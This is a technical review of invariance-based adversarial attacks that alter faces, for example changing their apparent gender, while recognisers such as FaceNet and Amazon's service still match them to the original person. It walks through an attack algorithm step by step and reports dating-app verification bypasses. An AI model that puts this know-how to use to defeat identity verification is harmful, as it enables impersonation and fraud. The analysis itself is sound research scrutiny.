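With a large fixed k, the search might never leave the original face. With k fixed at zero, nothing would hold the embedding. Tang and colleagues therefore start at k = 0, let the picture change, and raise k later to pull the target network's output back. After each step they apply the rule

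k ← k + η(βJ1 − J2 + max{J1 − Ĵ1, 0})

where J2 is the gender loss, Ĵ1 is a target value for J1, and η sets how fast k changes. They then clip k so that it stays between zero and a small upper limit.

The rule adapts one that Berthelot, Schumm and Metz (2017) introduced in *BEGAN* for training GANs. Their second network is an autoencoder with one loss on real images and another on generated ones. Because the two networks easily fall out of balance, *BEGAN* sets a ratio between the two losses in advance and uses feedback to maintain it. Its k also starts at zero. At each step, k changes by 0.001 times the current deviation from the chosen ratio, and it is kept between 0 and 1.

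The attack uses a ratio of β = J2/J1 = 0.001. At a distance of 1.00, that means a gender loss of 0.001, or a 99.9% probability for the new gender. If the gender loss falls below β times the distance, the first two terms of the rule, βJ1 − J2, become positive and k rises, so the search gives more weight to the distance. The third term, which is new, is zero until J1 exceeds its target (1.00 for faces) and then grows with the excess.

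Suppose the gender loss is 0.2, which means a probability of about 82% for the new gender. At a distance of 1.3, the bracket is

0.001 × 1.3 − 0.2 + (1.3 − 1.00) = +0.101

and k rises. At a distance of 0.9 the third term is zero and the bracket is

0.001 × 0.9 − 0.2 + 0 = −0.199

so k falls. Other combinations show how the two losses trade off:

| Distance | Gender loss | Bracket | Effect on k |
|---|---|---|---|
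| 1.3 | 0.2 | +0.101 | rises |
| 1.15 | 0.2 | −0.049 | falls |
| 1.15 | 0.05 | +0.101 | rises |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.199 | falls |
| 0.9 | 0.0005 | +0.0004 | rises slowly |

With a gender loss of 0.2, k begins to rise only when the distance exceeds about 1.20, not at the target of 1.00. A distance of 1.20 still counts as a match under a threshold of 1.242, but not under the stricter limit of 1.11. With that limit, the gender loss has to fall below about 0.116 before the rule raises k for a face that has just crossed it.

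The search favors the gender change still more strongly at the start. Even at the largest possible FaceNet distance of 2, the bracket is 1.002 minus the gender loss, so it is negative and k stays at zero as long as the new gender has a probability below about 37%. Every run that starts with a clearly male or clearly female face therefore begins by changing the gender with no identity constraint.

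Tang and colleagues give values for the other settings in their text but not for η, which considerably affects how quickly the weight k changes. If the bracketed term is 0.1 and the upper limit on k is 0.001, an η of 0.01 takes k from zero to the limit in one step, so k effectively switches between the two. An η of 0.0001 takes about a hundred steps.

### The algorithm step by step

With the printed errors corrected, the attack on one image runs as follows.

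1. Encode the image x and take the mean of its distribution as the starting point, z = μ(x), without adding noise. Set k to 0.
2. Compute the loss J_SA from the label loss for y′, the discriminator penalty (α = 0.01), the length of z (γ = 0.0001), and k times the target network's loss.
3. Use Adam with a learning rate of 0.005 to move z in the direction that lowers J_SA. All the networks stay as they are.
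4. Decode the new z into a picture x′ and compute the target network's loss J1 on it.
5. Update k by the rule above, with β = 0.001 and a target Ĵ1 of 1.00 for faces or 0.01 for digits.
6. If k is below 0, set it to 0. If it is above the upper limit, set it to the limit.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until z settles, then decode the final z and return the picture.

When the gradient keeps the same sign, Adam moves each latent number by about the learning rate at every step. Changing a latent number by 1, which is one standard deviation of the Gaussian, therefore takes about 200 steps. Tang and colleagues ran all their experiments on one graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, using faces cropped to 64 by 64 pixels.

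### From a "4" to a "5"

Tang and colleagues describe one run on handwritten digits in detail. The target network is a small classifier with 128 hidden units. The SVAE's classifier, which stands in for the oracle, has a test error of 1.36%, about half the target network's. The original image is a "4", and the new label is "5".

The picture starts as a 4, so the SVAE's loss for "5" is high and the target network's loss for "4" is low. With k at zero, the search quickly lowers the SVAE's loss. The picture gradually becomes a 5, and the target network's loss rises as its confidence in "4" drops. The discriminator's loss also rises, because z is moving away from the codes of real digits. Once the target network's loss is far enough above 0.01, k increases and the search brings that loss back down. The run ends with a picture of a 5 that the target network classifies as a "4" with 99.41% confidence.

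The final confidence of 99.41% is consistent with the settings. It corresponds to a loss of about 0.006, which is below the target loss of 0.01 (a confidence of about 99.0%), so the third term of the rule is zero at the end. From that point, k can rise only if the SVAE's classifier assigns "5" a probability above 99.999%. Otherwise k falls until the target network's loss rises above 0.01 again.

k rises whenever the bracketed sum is positive. This is a looser condition than the one Tang and colleagues describe, in which the target network's loss is above its target and the SVAE's loss is below the ratio set by β. For example, if the target network is 60% confident in "4" and the SVAE is 80% confident in "5", the two losses are 0.51 and 0.22. Their ratio is about 0.44, hundreds of times β, but the sum is +0.28, so k rises. The looser condition helps the attack, because waiting for the ratio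 to reach 0.001 would leave the target network's answer uncorrected for much longer.

In the other digit examples, the target network's confidence in the original label also falls first and recovers later. The search therefore differs from the method of Balasubramanian and colleagues, which tries to stay on one level set all the way from goose to terrier. In this search, the intermediate pictures can leave the region where the network assigns the original label, so the result shows only that the network gives the same label to the original 4 and the finished 5.

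Tang and colleagues credit the discriminator with keeping z where the SVAE's classifier gives reliable gradients. The rise in the discriminator's loss is consistent with this, because it shows z approaching the edge of the familiar region. Measuring how much the discriminator contributes would require repeating the run with α set to zero and comparing the finished digits.

### Errors in the printed description

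The preprint contains several inconsistencies that anyone implementing the attack has to resolve. Some are just misprints, but others change how the program behaves.

- **The upper limit on k** is 0.001 in the text and 0.005 in the algorithm. For faces, the larger value raises the greatest possible contribution of the distance term from 0.002 to 0.01, as much as the discriminator can contribute.
- **β** appears both as the ratio J2/J1, which changes at every step, and as a constant, 0.001. A program that recomputed the ratio at every step would make βJ1 − J2 exactly zero each time. Only the third term would remain, which is never negative, so k could rise but never fall. The constant is the sensible reading. As in BEGAN, the equation describes the balance that the feedback is meant to reach.
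- **The last line** of the algorithm applies the encoder to the final latent vector, although only the decoder can turn a latent vector into a picture.
- **The sign of the update** is the same in training and in the attack. Both algorithms add a gradient step, but training maximises its objective and the attack minimises its loss. With the same sign convention in both, the attack would push z in the wrong direction.

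One smaller slip is a sentence in which the decoder produces the codes for the discriminator, when it should be the encoder. Another is the use of "variance" for σ(x), which must be a standard deviation if z = μ + σε. The algorithm repeats its loop until convergence but doesn't include a convergence test. The terminology can also mislead because the later version of the preprint calls the SVAE's classifier f2 "the attacker", while the earlier version calls it the oracle.

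### Why a low loss is not a successful attack

Tang and colleagues argue that convergence is guaranteed because J_SA cannot fall below zero. A loss with a lower bound does approach some value if it decreases at every step. But Adam doesn't lower the loss at every step, and the rule for k changes the loss itself between steps, so the argument doesn't apply as it stands.

Even if the search settles, the result may be a failed attack. Suppose the SVAE's classifier gives the new gender a probability of 99.9%, k is 0.001, and FaceNet's distance is 1.5. The gender term contributes 0.001 and the distance term 0.0015, for a total of 0.0025. FaceNet classifies the faces as two different people, so the attack fails. At a distance of 1.0, the attack would succeed and the total would be 0.0020. This difference of 0.0005 is smaller than the change a modest shift in the discriminator's output can produce.

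An attacker therefore has to check identity and gender separately. To check identity, the attacker passes the decoded image through FaceNet and compares the distance with the match threshold. Checking gender requires people, or at least a gender classifier that works on images, because f2 could label z "female" while the decoded face still looked male. When Tang and colleagues applied both checks to 1,000 faces, about three in ten attempts failed.

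## How often did the attack succeed, and how strong is the evidence?

Tang and colleagues report an average success rate of 69.8% against FaceNet. They ran the attack on the first 1,000 images of CelebA's validation set, each cropped to 64 by 64 pixels. The SVAE's gender classifier, which guided the search, was 94.9% accurate, and the FaceNet model scored 99.05% on LFW. An attempt had to meet three conditions to count as a success:

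- FaceNet recognises the two pictures as the same person, with 1.242 as the match threshold. The network's own output decides this.
- The two pictures show different genders, and therefore different people. Thirty annotators judged this.
- The altered picture is a face. The same annotators judged this.

Tang and colleagues stress that a weaker network guided an attack on a stronger one, but the two networks' accuracies come from different tasks, so we can't tell from them which network is stronger. The comparison is fair in the digit experiment, where the guiding network was better, with about half the target's test error. They give examples of the digit attack but no overall success rate.

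### What the average leaves open

With thirty annotators, an average of 69.8% could mean that 698 pictures convinced all of them and 302 convinced none. It could also mean that FaceNet matched all 1,000 pictures and each one convinced about 21 annotators. Under the 70% agreement rule that Tramèr and colleagues used for digits, the success rate would still be 69.8% in the first case but could be close to 100% in the second. Sampling error matters less, because it is only about 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 pictures.

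Tang and colleagues don't break down the failures. Every success required a match, so FaceNet must have matched at least 698 of the altered faces. The other attempts may have failed because the embedding moved too far, which would count in FaceNet's favour. Or the picture may still have looked male or become badly blurred, which would only show the generator's limits. They also don't mention any control pictures. Including unedited faces decoded at the same low quality would have shown how often annotators misjudge gender in a blurred picture.

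### Which FaceNet?

Tang and colleagues describe the target as a FaceNet trained on CelebA, the same dataset as the test images. This is probably a mistake. In an earlier version of their preprint, they credit the model to a public repository by the programmer David Sandberg. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces the repository's table of models. In that table, the model with an LFW accuracy of 0.9905 was trained on CASIA-WebFace, a different collection of celebrity photographs. If this was the model they used, the result is a little more general than their description implies, because the network had not learned from the CelebA photographs, although many of the same celebrities may appear in both sets.

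The threshold also came from another network. The Swiss research institute Idiap explains in *Resnet V1 trained by David Sandberg* that Schroff and colleagues released neither their trained model nor their training data, and that Sandberg's version is the closest open-source implementation. Two networks with the same design but different training can place the same pair of faces at different distances. Tang and colleagues do not report recalibrating the threshold.

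Image preparation raises a similar problem. OpenVINO's *facenet-20180408-102900* (2018), a documentation page for the CASIA-WebFace model, lists an input size of 160 by 160 pixels, so a 64-pixel face has to be enlarged two and a half times. The page also gives fixed constants for rescaling the pixel values, whereas Tang and colleagues mention "whitening", which usually means rescaling each picture by its own mean and spread.

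Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, re-examined methods that alter photographs to mislead face recognisers. Switching between each network's published preprocessing and the preprocessing in researchers' released code changed the success rate against individual networks by up to 25 percentage points.

### What a distance of 1.242 means

Schroff and colleagues tuned the 1.242 threshold for accuracy on LFW. The standard LFW test contains 3,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people, so a false match and a false non-match reduce accuracy equally. At 99.63% accuracy, their network made about 22 errors. If all of them were false matches, the false match rate was 0.7%, or about 1 in 135. The rate may have been much lower, but 3,000 pairs of different people are too few to measure a rate of one in a million.

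If Tang and colleagues' program applied this squared-distance threshold to plain distances, as their formula implies, the limit was looser than the one Schroff and colleagues set. A plain distance of 1.242 is a squared distance of 1.54, which allows an angle of 77 degrees between two embeddings instead of 68. Schroff and colleagues illustrate their scale with photographs of two people in different poses and lighting. The pairs showing different people have squared distances between 1.22 and 1.33, or plain distances between 1.10 and 1.15, so a plain threshold of 1.242 would count each pair as the same person.

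Deployed systems start from the false match rate they can tolerate and set the threshold to achieve it. *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* (2019) cites guidelines from Frontex, the European Union's border agency, which recommend a rate of 0.1% for automated border control. For FaceNet, *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) lists these thresholds:

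| False match rate | Listed threshold | Plain distance, if the listed value is squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

These values may belong to a different trained version of FaceNet, so they are only a rough guide. But on either reading, all of them are below 1.00, the distance at which the attack largely stops pulling the embedding back. A picture that ended at exactly 1.00 would count as a success in the experiment but fail at a border gate set to the Frontex rate.

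How far the 69.8% would fall depends on the distribution of distances among the successful pictures, but Tang and colleagues report distances only for selected examples. They give six for a later variant of the attack, which uses the face generator StyleGAN and doesn't control gender. Four are between 0.63 and 0.76 and would still match at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The other two are about 1.05 and would not. An attacker facing a stricter system could lower the target distance from 1.00 to, for example, 0.70. The search would then have less room to change the face, and nobody has measured how many attempts would still succeed.

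Related attacks provide some evidence that a borrowed threshold can inflate results. Parlayıcı and colleagues surveyed thirteen methods and found that ten used the same four thresholds, which researchers had copied from paper to paper since 2021. The thresholds were meant to give a false match rate of 1%, but on whole, unaligned photographs the rate was 2.3% to 5.4%. Correcting the thresholds more than halved two published success rates for impersonation, where the attacker wants one person's photograph to match another person.

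### The missing baseline

How much the attack adds depends on how many faces would still match after an ordinary gender change. Tang and colleagues produced such faces by running the SVAE with the identity weight k fixed at zero, which removed FaceNet's influence. They show the faces and say that hair colour, face direction and expression mostly stayed the same, but they give no FaceNet distances. If 60% of these faces already matched at the 1.242 threshold, the identity term would account for only about ten points of the 69.8%, but if 5% matched, it would account for nearly all of it.

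The records of the original runs would contain part of the answer. While the distance is below 1.00, k stays at zero unless the gender loss drops below about 0.001. Any run that reached a convincing new gender before k first rose therefore produced a match without using the identity term, and those runs would be easy to count.

A second baseline would be the distance between each photograph and its unedited reconstruction, which would show how much of the margin the autoencoder's blur uses up. Blur could also help the attacker if FaceNet places low-quality faces close together. Comparing decoded faces of unrelated people would test this.

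The choice of comparison photograph probably helps the attack too. FaceNet compared each altered face with the photograph the SVAE had made it from, so the two are likely to share pose, lighting and expression. A phone or a border gate compares a new picture with one taken on another occasion. Parlayıcı and colleagues base their practical claims partly on a gallery of independent photographs of each subject. The same test here would show whether FaceNet also matches the altered woman to other photographs of the man, or only to the one she was made from.

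### Later work

Few studies have followed up on the experiment. *Type I Attack for Generative Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to attacking generative models themselves, so it doesn't retest the result on faces. *Type-I Generative Adversarial Attack* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a replication. It reran the SVAE attack on FaceNet to compare it with its own method and reported a success rate of 69.3%, almost the same as the original figure.

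The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because He and colleagues define success as the share of altered pictures to which the target network still gives the original label, and they mention no human judges. By that definition, an attack that returned every photograph unchanged would score 100% against FaceNet. The same flaw affects their tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One classifier recognised 76.0% of the clean images, so leaving them unchanged would have scored higher than both the SVAE (73.2%) and their own method (75.2%).

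The rerun also gives 1.06 as an example of the match threshold, while Tang and colleagues used 1.242, so the two percentages seem to measure different things. Still, the rerun suggests that other people can rebuild the SVAE and that its pictures often stay close to the originals in FaceNet's embedding, possibly within a stricter limit than 1.242. No later study appears to have repeated the test with human annotators.

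### Could a hidden pattern be doing the work?

The usual reading is that FaceNet gives too little weight to the visible signs of gender. Another possible explanation is that the decoder adds a faint pattern to the woman's face that makes FaceNet match her to the man. The finished picture would then be x′ = g + δ, where g is a clean picture of the new face and δ is a change too faint for people to see. g alone would lie beyond the match threshold, and g + δ would lie within it. This would make the example partly a small-perturbation attack on the new face, and it would be weak evidence about how FaceNet handles gender.

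The search could produce such a pattern because it uses FaceNet's gradient, as a small-perturbation attack does. A few suitable directions in the latent space might be enough, even though the decoder can't produce arbitrary noise, because the search has to control only one distance. The pattern needn't be fine-grained, since people can also overlook a slight change of shading across a cheek.

He and colleagues show that pictures made by a generative attack can also work as small-perturbation examples. The pictures from their method differ imperceptibly from real images of the new class. Their generator is not the SVAE, so this does not show that the SVAE's pictures also work this way.

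In their transfer tests, they made SVAE examples against each of five ImageNet classifiers and showed them to the other four. Between 72.5% and 75.3% of the examples kept the original label on the classifier they were made for. On the others, the median was about 14%, and only transfers between two closely related networks exceeded 50%. Whether an example keeps its label therefore depends heavily on the particular network. Either a hidden pattern or blind spots that differ between classifiers would explain this, but neither possibility has been tested for faces.

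Tang and colleagues' smoothing test suggests the opposite. Filtering the altered faces rarely moved their embeddings by more than 1.2, although a smaller move could still have stopped a face from matching.

Several tests could help to separate the two explanations:

| Test | If a hidden pattern holds the match | If FaceNet overlooks the visible change |
|---|---|---|
| Run the gender change with k = 0 | few faces match | many faces still match |
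| Shift the finished picture by half a pixel, or blur it slightly | the distance rises sharply | the distance changes little |
| Redraw the finished face with a separately trained autoencoder | the match usually disappears | the match usually survives |
| Show the finished face to a second recogniser | it usually reports different people | it often reports the same person |

A low match rate with k = 0 would not prove that a pattern is at work, because the identity term might instead steer the search towards a woman who visibly resembles the man, for example one with his eyes and nose. To check, one could compare the pictures made with and without the identity term. If people can't tell them apart but only the one made with the term matches, the difference must lie in something people can't see.

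The half-pixel shift may do little to disrupt coarse patterns. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that it reduced the success rate of a standard small-perturbation attack by up to 55.5 percentage points, but that of an attack with coarser patterns by at most 3.5. Since a blurry decoder would be more likely to produce coarse patterns, a match that disappeared after the shift would be better evidence than one that survived. Redrawing the face should remove coarse patterns as well as fine ones, but it discards some real detail, so the original photograph has to go through the same process for comparison.

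Testing the altered faces on a second recogniser would take little effort, because Sandberg's repository also offers a model trained on another dataset, VGGFace2, with an LFW accuracy of 0.9965. If that model also matched the faces to their original identities, a pattern fitted to the first network would be a less likely explanation for the first network's matches, although such patterns sometimes carry over between similar networks. If it didn't, the attack may rely on such a pattern, or the second network might respond to signs of gender that the first one ignores.

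## Which other generative models can do this?

The attack can use generators other than the SVAE, whose faces are small and blurry. Tang and colleagues argue that any generator works if its latent vectors follow a known distribution, and they repeat the attack with two GANs. Other researchers have since made faces that a recogniser matches to someone who looks different, though often for other purposes. To compare their results, readers need to know what each method holds constant and who judged that the person had changed.

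### Moving away from a starting face

A basic GAN has no encoder, so this version of the attack starts from a latent vector z instead of a photograph. The generator G turns z into a face. The attack then looks for a second vector z′, at least a set distance from the first, whose face gets the same answer from the target network:

f1(G(z′)) = f1(G(z)), with ‖z′ − z‖² ≥ ε

Tang and colleagues adapted the idea from an earlier attack that did the reverse, moving the latent vector only slightly to change the classifier's answer. Their loss is

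L(z′) = k J1 + max{ε − ‖z′ − z‖², 0}

J1 is again the target network's loss, which for FaceNet is now the distance between the embeddings of the two generated faces. The second term adds a penalty when z′ is too close to z and is zero once the squared distance between them reaches ε. The weight k stays constant.

For FaceNet, k is 0.001 and ε is 0.35, so the identity term can never exceed 0.002, while the second term starts at 0.35. The search therefore begins by moving away from z, with little influence from FaceNet. Once z′ reaches the required distance from z, only the identity term remains. If that term pulls z′ back inside this distance, the second term pushes it out again. The search then tends to move around a sphere centred on z, towards a point where FaceNet's distance is smaller.

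Tang and colleagues first tested handwritten digits using AC-GAN, a GAN with an added classifier that predicts each image's class. In the pairs they show, the two digits look different, but LeNet, a small digit classifier, gives them the same label. For faces they used StyleGAN, which turns 512 latent numbers into a 1024 by 1024 picture, with 256 times as many pixels as the SVAE's output. The FaceNet distances of their six pairs range from 0.632 to 1.048, all below the 1.242 threshold for different identities. The extra resolution mainly benefits human viewers, because the picture has to shrink to FaceNet's input size before the comparison.

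Tang and colleagues report no success rate or annotators' judgements for StyleGAN. This version can't be used to choose the direction of the change, for example from male to female, because its loss contains only FaceNet's distance and the latent distance, neither of which specifies gender. The gradient of the latent distance moves z′ farther from z in whatever direction it has already gone. At z′ = z that gradient is zero, so the search needs a small random step to start, and this step partly determines where it ends.

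FaceNet's identity term favours changes that an attacker would not want. The network learned to match photographs of one person across poses and lighting, so the easiest way to move far from z without moving the embedding may be to turn the head or change the background, and FaceNet would be right to match those pictures. The results would also be harder to judge than the SVAE's. Annotators could check the SVAE's images for a change of gender, but here they would have to decide whether two unfamiliar faces of the same gender belong to one person.

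With AC-GAN, an attack on digits can target a chosen label by adding a term that uses the model's built-in classifier to reward that label. StyleGAN has no such classifier, and Tang and colleagues leave a targeted version to future work. The starting face is also usually synthetic, so to attack a real person, someone would first have to find a latent vector that reproduces that person's photograph.

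This attack replaces the human oracle with a rule that two latent vectors count as different if they are far enough apart. The printed value of ε makes that rule look very weak. A typical StyleGAN latent vector has a length of about 22.6, and two random ones are about 32 apart. A squared distance of 0.35 is a distance of only 0.59, which would hardly change a face. Tang and colleagues may have averaged the squared differences over the 512 numbers instead of summing them, in which case the required distance is about 13.4. That would be enough for a large change but wouldn't guarantee one.

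### Attacking the generator itself

Sun and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original attack, made the generative model the target. They looked for an input very different from the original that leads to nearly the same output. For a variational autoencoder with encoder e and decoder d, the printed loss is

‖d(e(x)) − x₀‖ + λ‖x − x₀‖

where x₀ is the original image and x the altered one. The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The second is supposed to drive the input away, so λ has to be negative, although the paper doesn't say so. With a positive λ, minimising the loss would simply bring x back to x₀.

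On CelebA, the altered inputs differed from the originals by an average of 0.308, measured as a root-mean-square difference on pixel values between 0 and 1. The two reconstructions differed by 0.029, less than the autoencoder's ordinary reconstruction error of 0.040 on these faces. The average FaceNet distance between the two reconstructions was 0.453, below the limit of 1.2 that Sun and colleagues used. With a second recogniser, InsightFace, the similarity between them was 0.878, where 0.6 counts as a match.

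Those recognisers compared the two outputs with each other, not the altered input with the original photograph, so the experiment doesn't show a recogniser making a false match. The inputs are also meaningless images rather than faces, so an oracle with a "garbage" label would reject them, as would anyone who looked at them.

Such inputs are bound to exist, because an encoder that compresses thousands of pixel values into a short code has to give many different images almost the same code, and most possible images are noise. The decoder has learned to draw only faces, so it draws one even when the code came from noise. A convincing picture of a second person with the same reconstruction would be a stronger result, because it would mean that the encoder discards information people use to tell real faces apart. Sun and colleagues suggest that even a meaningless input could cause trouble where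 autoencoders compress data for transmission, since the receiver could decode a noise image into a clean picture.

They also attacked StyleGAN by changing the intermediate vector that it computes from z to control the picture's style. The altered vectors produced faces that still looked like the originals, with an average FaceNet distance of 0.332, so a recogniser that matches them has made no mistake. The result weakens the latent-distance rule in Tang and colleagues' GAN attack, because it suggests that a generator's internal numbers can change a good deal without producing a new face. However, it is unclear how far the vectors moved, because the text gives every deviation as above 150%, but the table of results gives an average of 0.188.

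### One person and two dating apps

In *Face Verification Bypass*, a Stanford University study, Sarda (2022) tested the verification systems of Bumble and Tinder. These dating apps check that a profile is genuine by comparing its photographs with a picture the user takes inside the app. Sarda used GANs to generate faces that looked different from her own, including some of the other gender, but had similar embeddings, and submitted them as profile pictures.

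Generated faces passed verification on both Tinder and Bumble, but the gender-switched ones passed only on Bumble, and that took two attempts. These results all come from one person's face, and Sarda doesn't say how many attempts the other pictures needed.

She gives more detail for a recogniser of her own, which accepted distances below 0.7. She compared three gender-switched pictures with two photographs of herself:

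| Gender-switched picture | Distance to first photograph | Distance to second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.736 | 0.618 |
| b | 0.683 | 0.597 |
| c | 0.748 | 0.633 |

Only picture b matched both photographs. Each of the others matched one and narrowly missed the other, so the result depended on which photograph of the real person was the reference.

The app results also lack a control. In an early version of Sarda's own system, an unedited photograph of a stranger matched her face, although it stopped matching after she rebuilt the system with more images. Without knowing how often Bumble accepted unrelated photographs in 2022, we can't tell how much of the success came from the generated faces.

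### Generating a face from an embedding

Newer generators create faces from an embedding, whereas the methods described so far start with a face and check its embedding. *Arc2Face* (2024) presents a diffusion model that generates varied, realistic images of a person from only an embedding computed by ArcFace, a widely used recogniser. *Arc2Avatar* (2025), which builds on it, explains the mechanism. ArcFace turns a cropped face into 512 numbers, and another network converts these into the format that Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, normally receives from a text prompt. Stable Diffusion then uses this input to guide the removal of noise, producing an image of 512 by 512 pixels. Changing the random starting noise while keeping the embedding fixed changes the details that the embedding doesn't determine.

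Generating many faces from one embedding looks like a good way to find out what a recogniser ignores. One could generate a thousand faces and count how many look like men and how many look like women. If the embedding determines gender, nearly all the faces should appear to be the same gender, so a mixture would suggest that it doesn't. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

The closest measurement is in *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026), which tests how well various methods reconstruct faces from embeddings. It uses an image classifier to compare 1,500 reconstructed faces with their originals on seven binary attributes, including gender. The reported score is the overall agreement, which combines gender with attributes such as glasses and hair shade, and it isn't limited to faces that still match the original identity.

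The same tests show that fixing the input embedding doesn't guarantee that the output will keep the same identity score. ArcFace gave Arc2Face's pictures an average similarity of only 0.24 to the originals, where 1 means identical, and *Unmasking Face Embeddings* considers this well short of a genuine match. Anyone counting genders among the pictures would therefore have to run each one back through the recogniser and discard those that no longer matched.

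Arc2Face works with ArcFace's embeddings, but other recognisers arrange theirs differently. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore trains a translator to convert one recogniser's embeddings into those that an existing generator takes as input. If the translation is slightly off, the generator still produces a human face, but the face no longer passes as the same person.

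Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DiffMI*, use a diffusion model that takes no embedding as input, and search for starting noise that the model will turn into a matching face. The noise has 196,608 values (3 × 256 × 256). From 1,000 noise samples, they take the three whose faces are closest to the target embedding. They then adjust the noise in small steps, within a limit on the total change, until the similarity reaches about 0.98 or 0.99. That is far above the match threshold and about as high as the similarity between any two real photographs of one person.

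DiffMI therefore varies the noise to match the target embedding, much as the SVAE attack varies z. However, DiffMI is meant to recover what the person looks like, so people should agree with the recogniser, whereas a Type I attack requires them to disagree. DiffMI also starts from the closest of 1,000 faces, which makes a change of gender less likely.

Even so, people and the recogniser disagreed fairly often. Ten participants looked at reconstructions made to match embeddings from PartialFace, a recogniser designed to resist this kind of attack. PartialFace matched every reconstruction from the LFW photographs to its original, but participants thought the two showed the same person only 71.5% of the time. Some of the remaining 28.5% must come from the ordinary difficulty of recognising strangers, and the rest would come from unintended invariance-based examples. The participants were asked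 about identity, so their answers don't show whether any reconstruction changed gender.

Wang and colleagues also check each reconstruction on recognisers not used in the search. Faces made to match FaceNet's embeddings of LFW photographs always matched on FaceNet, but matched only 80.8% to 93.4% of the time on three other recognisers. They count a match that holds only on the target network as a failure, because it may come from artefacts fitted to that network.

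In this literature, "Type I" and "Type II" also have another meaning, unrelated to false positives and false negatives. In the DiffMI study, Wang and colleagues define Type I accuracy as the share of reconstructions that match the photograph whose embedding the attacker used. They define Type II accuracy as the share of comparisons in which a reconstruction matches a different photograph of the same person. By these definitions, Tang and colleagues measured only Type I accuracy. They did not test against independent photographs, which would have given a Type II accuracy.

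### Choosing the gender and keeping the match

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) measured gender change together with the match decision in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, partly using Arc2Face. They set out to generate faces that look different from a given person, have an attribute the attacker chooses, and still match that person.

They collect the embeddings of many faces of one gender and find the main directions in which these vary. Faces generated from combinations of those directions nearly always have that gender, judging by the examples they show. To turn a man's picture into a woman's, they take his embedding, find the nearest point in the space spanned by the female directions, rescale it to length one, and use a generator to draw a face from the result.

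The nearest point has to be close enough to the embedding to count as a match. Kim and colleagues prove that, for a random embedding of d numbers and a space spanned by k directions, the squared cosine of the angle between the embedding and its nearest point averages k/d. With 100 directions and 512 numbers, that average is 0.195, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.44 and an angle of about 64 degrees. Many recognisers accept angles up to roughly 70 degrees, so the nearest point usually counts as a match. About 60 directions would be enough on average.

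Here the embedding reflects gender, since male and female faces have their own directions. The attack works because the threshold is loose enough that a point among the female faces still counts as the same man. This differs from the usual account of Type I attacks, in which the network misses a change that people notice.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on Amazon's commercial face comparison service. An attempt counted as a success only if the service matched the two pictures and the new one had the intended gender. They used two generators, Arc2Face and an older network called NbNet, and ran the service at its default threshold of 0.8 and at the 0.99 that Amazon recommends for law enforcement. FairFace, the second source of photographs, is a demographically balanced collection.

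| Photographs | Change | NbNet at 0.8 | NbNet at 0.99 | Arc2Face at 0.8 | Arc2Face at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | to male | 91.5% | 6.0% | 79.6% | 0% |
| LFW | to female | 86.5% | 4.5% | 66.6% | 1.2% |
| FairFace | to male | 93.9% | 13.7% | 84.5% | 3.3% |
| FairFace | to female | 91.0% | 12.3% | 71.2% | 2.2% |

These are the best figures available for changing gender while the match decision stays the same, and they cover thousands of faces. The success rate depends heavily on the threshold. With Arc2Face, a method that works on two thirds or more of faces at the default threshold almost never works at the strict one. Kim and colleagues found the same when they trained a recogniser from scratch to use a stricter threshold, which cut the success rate by more than 80%.

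Amazon's own software, rather than people, decided whether each new face was male or female, a weakness that Tang and colleagues' 69.8% doesn't share. In a successful attempt, one Amazon service reports that the two pictures show the same person and another reports the new gender. This is good evidence that the two services' outputs are inconsistent, but weaker evidence about what a viewer would say. The results also cover only whether the similarity score passes a threshold, so they don't show how often gender changes when the score itself stays constant.

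Kim and colleagues also tried the method on dating apps, using pictures of themselves. They got verification badges on Bumble, Badoo and Tinder with the generated faces, and in some cases the person who took the test differed in gender from the face on the profile. They describe the result on Tinder as partial and don't say how many attempts they made on any app.

### Faces that match many people

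A master face is a single picture that a recogniser matches to as many different people as possible. Formally, it is the face b that maximises the number of people v in a database for whom the distance between f1(b) and f1(v) is below the match threshold. A Type I attack instead varies the picture while keeping the person it has to match fixed.

Such faces can exist because embeddings are spread unevenly over the sphere, so a picture in a crowded region has many neighbours. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) recount that early versions, found by searching StyleGAN's latent space, worked only on outdated recognisers and did no better than a stranger's photograph against modern ones.

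Their own method chooses a few points on the sphere that together fall within the match threshold of as many faces as possible, then generates a picture for each. They tested it on Amazon's service at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. With five attempts per person, an attacker who knew nothing about the people in LFW could match 0.143% of them using master faces, compared with 0.049% using five randomly chosen photographs. Across all their tests on Amazon, the improvement was between 1.75 and 6.57 times.

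The five master faces made for Amazon's service look like white men, and Paik and colleagues were surprised that they also matched women and people who are not white. They attribute this to their method, which can only produce faces from a limited set of directions in the embedding space. Those directions come from a web collection in which white men are probably over-represented. The method can therefore draw a point close to many women's embeddings as a man's face that is still near enough to match them. The geometry is the same as in the gender experiment, except that here nobody chose the gender. Paik and colleagues show examples of the women who matched but don't count them, so the share of matches that cross gender is unknown.

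## How do other methods that edit gender or other attributes differ?

Researchers also edit faces with generative models for other purposes. Most of these methods are designed to produce a different combination of responses from people, gender classifiers and face recognisers than the Type I attack. The table shows the intended responses for each kind of method.

| Method | What people see | Gender classifier's output | Face recogniser's output |
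|---|---|---|---|
| Type I attack | a face of the other gender | the new gender | same person |
| Attribute edit against a gender classifier | the original person and gender, with a change such as glasses | the wrong gender | plays no part |
| Attribute edit for impersonation | the original person, with a change such as new hair colour | plays no part | someone else, chosen by the attacker |
| Gender-privacy tool | nearly the original face | the wrong gender, or no better than a guess | same person |

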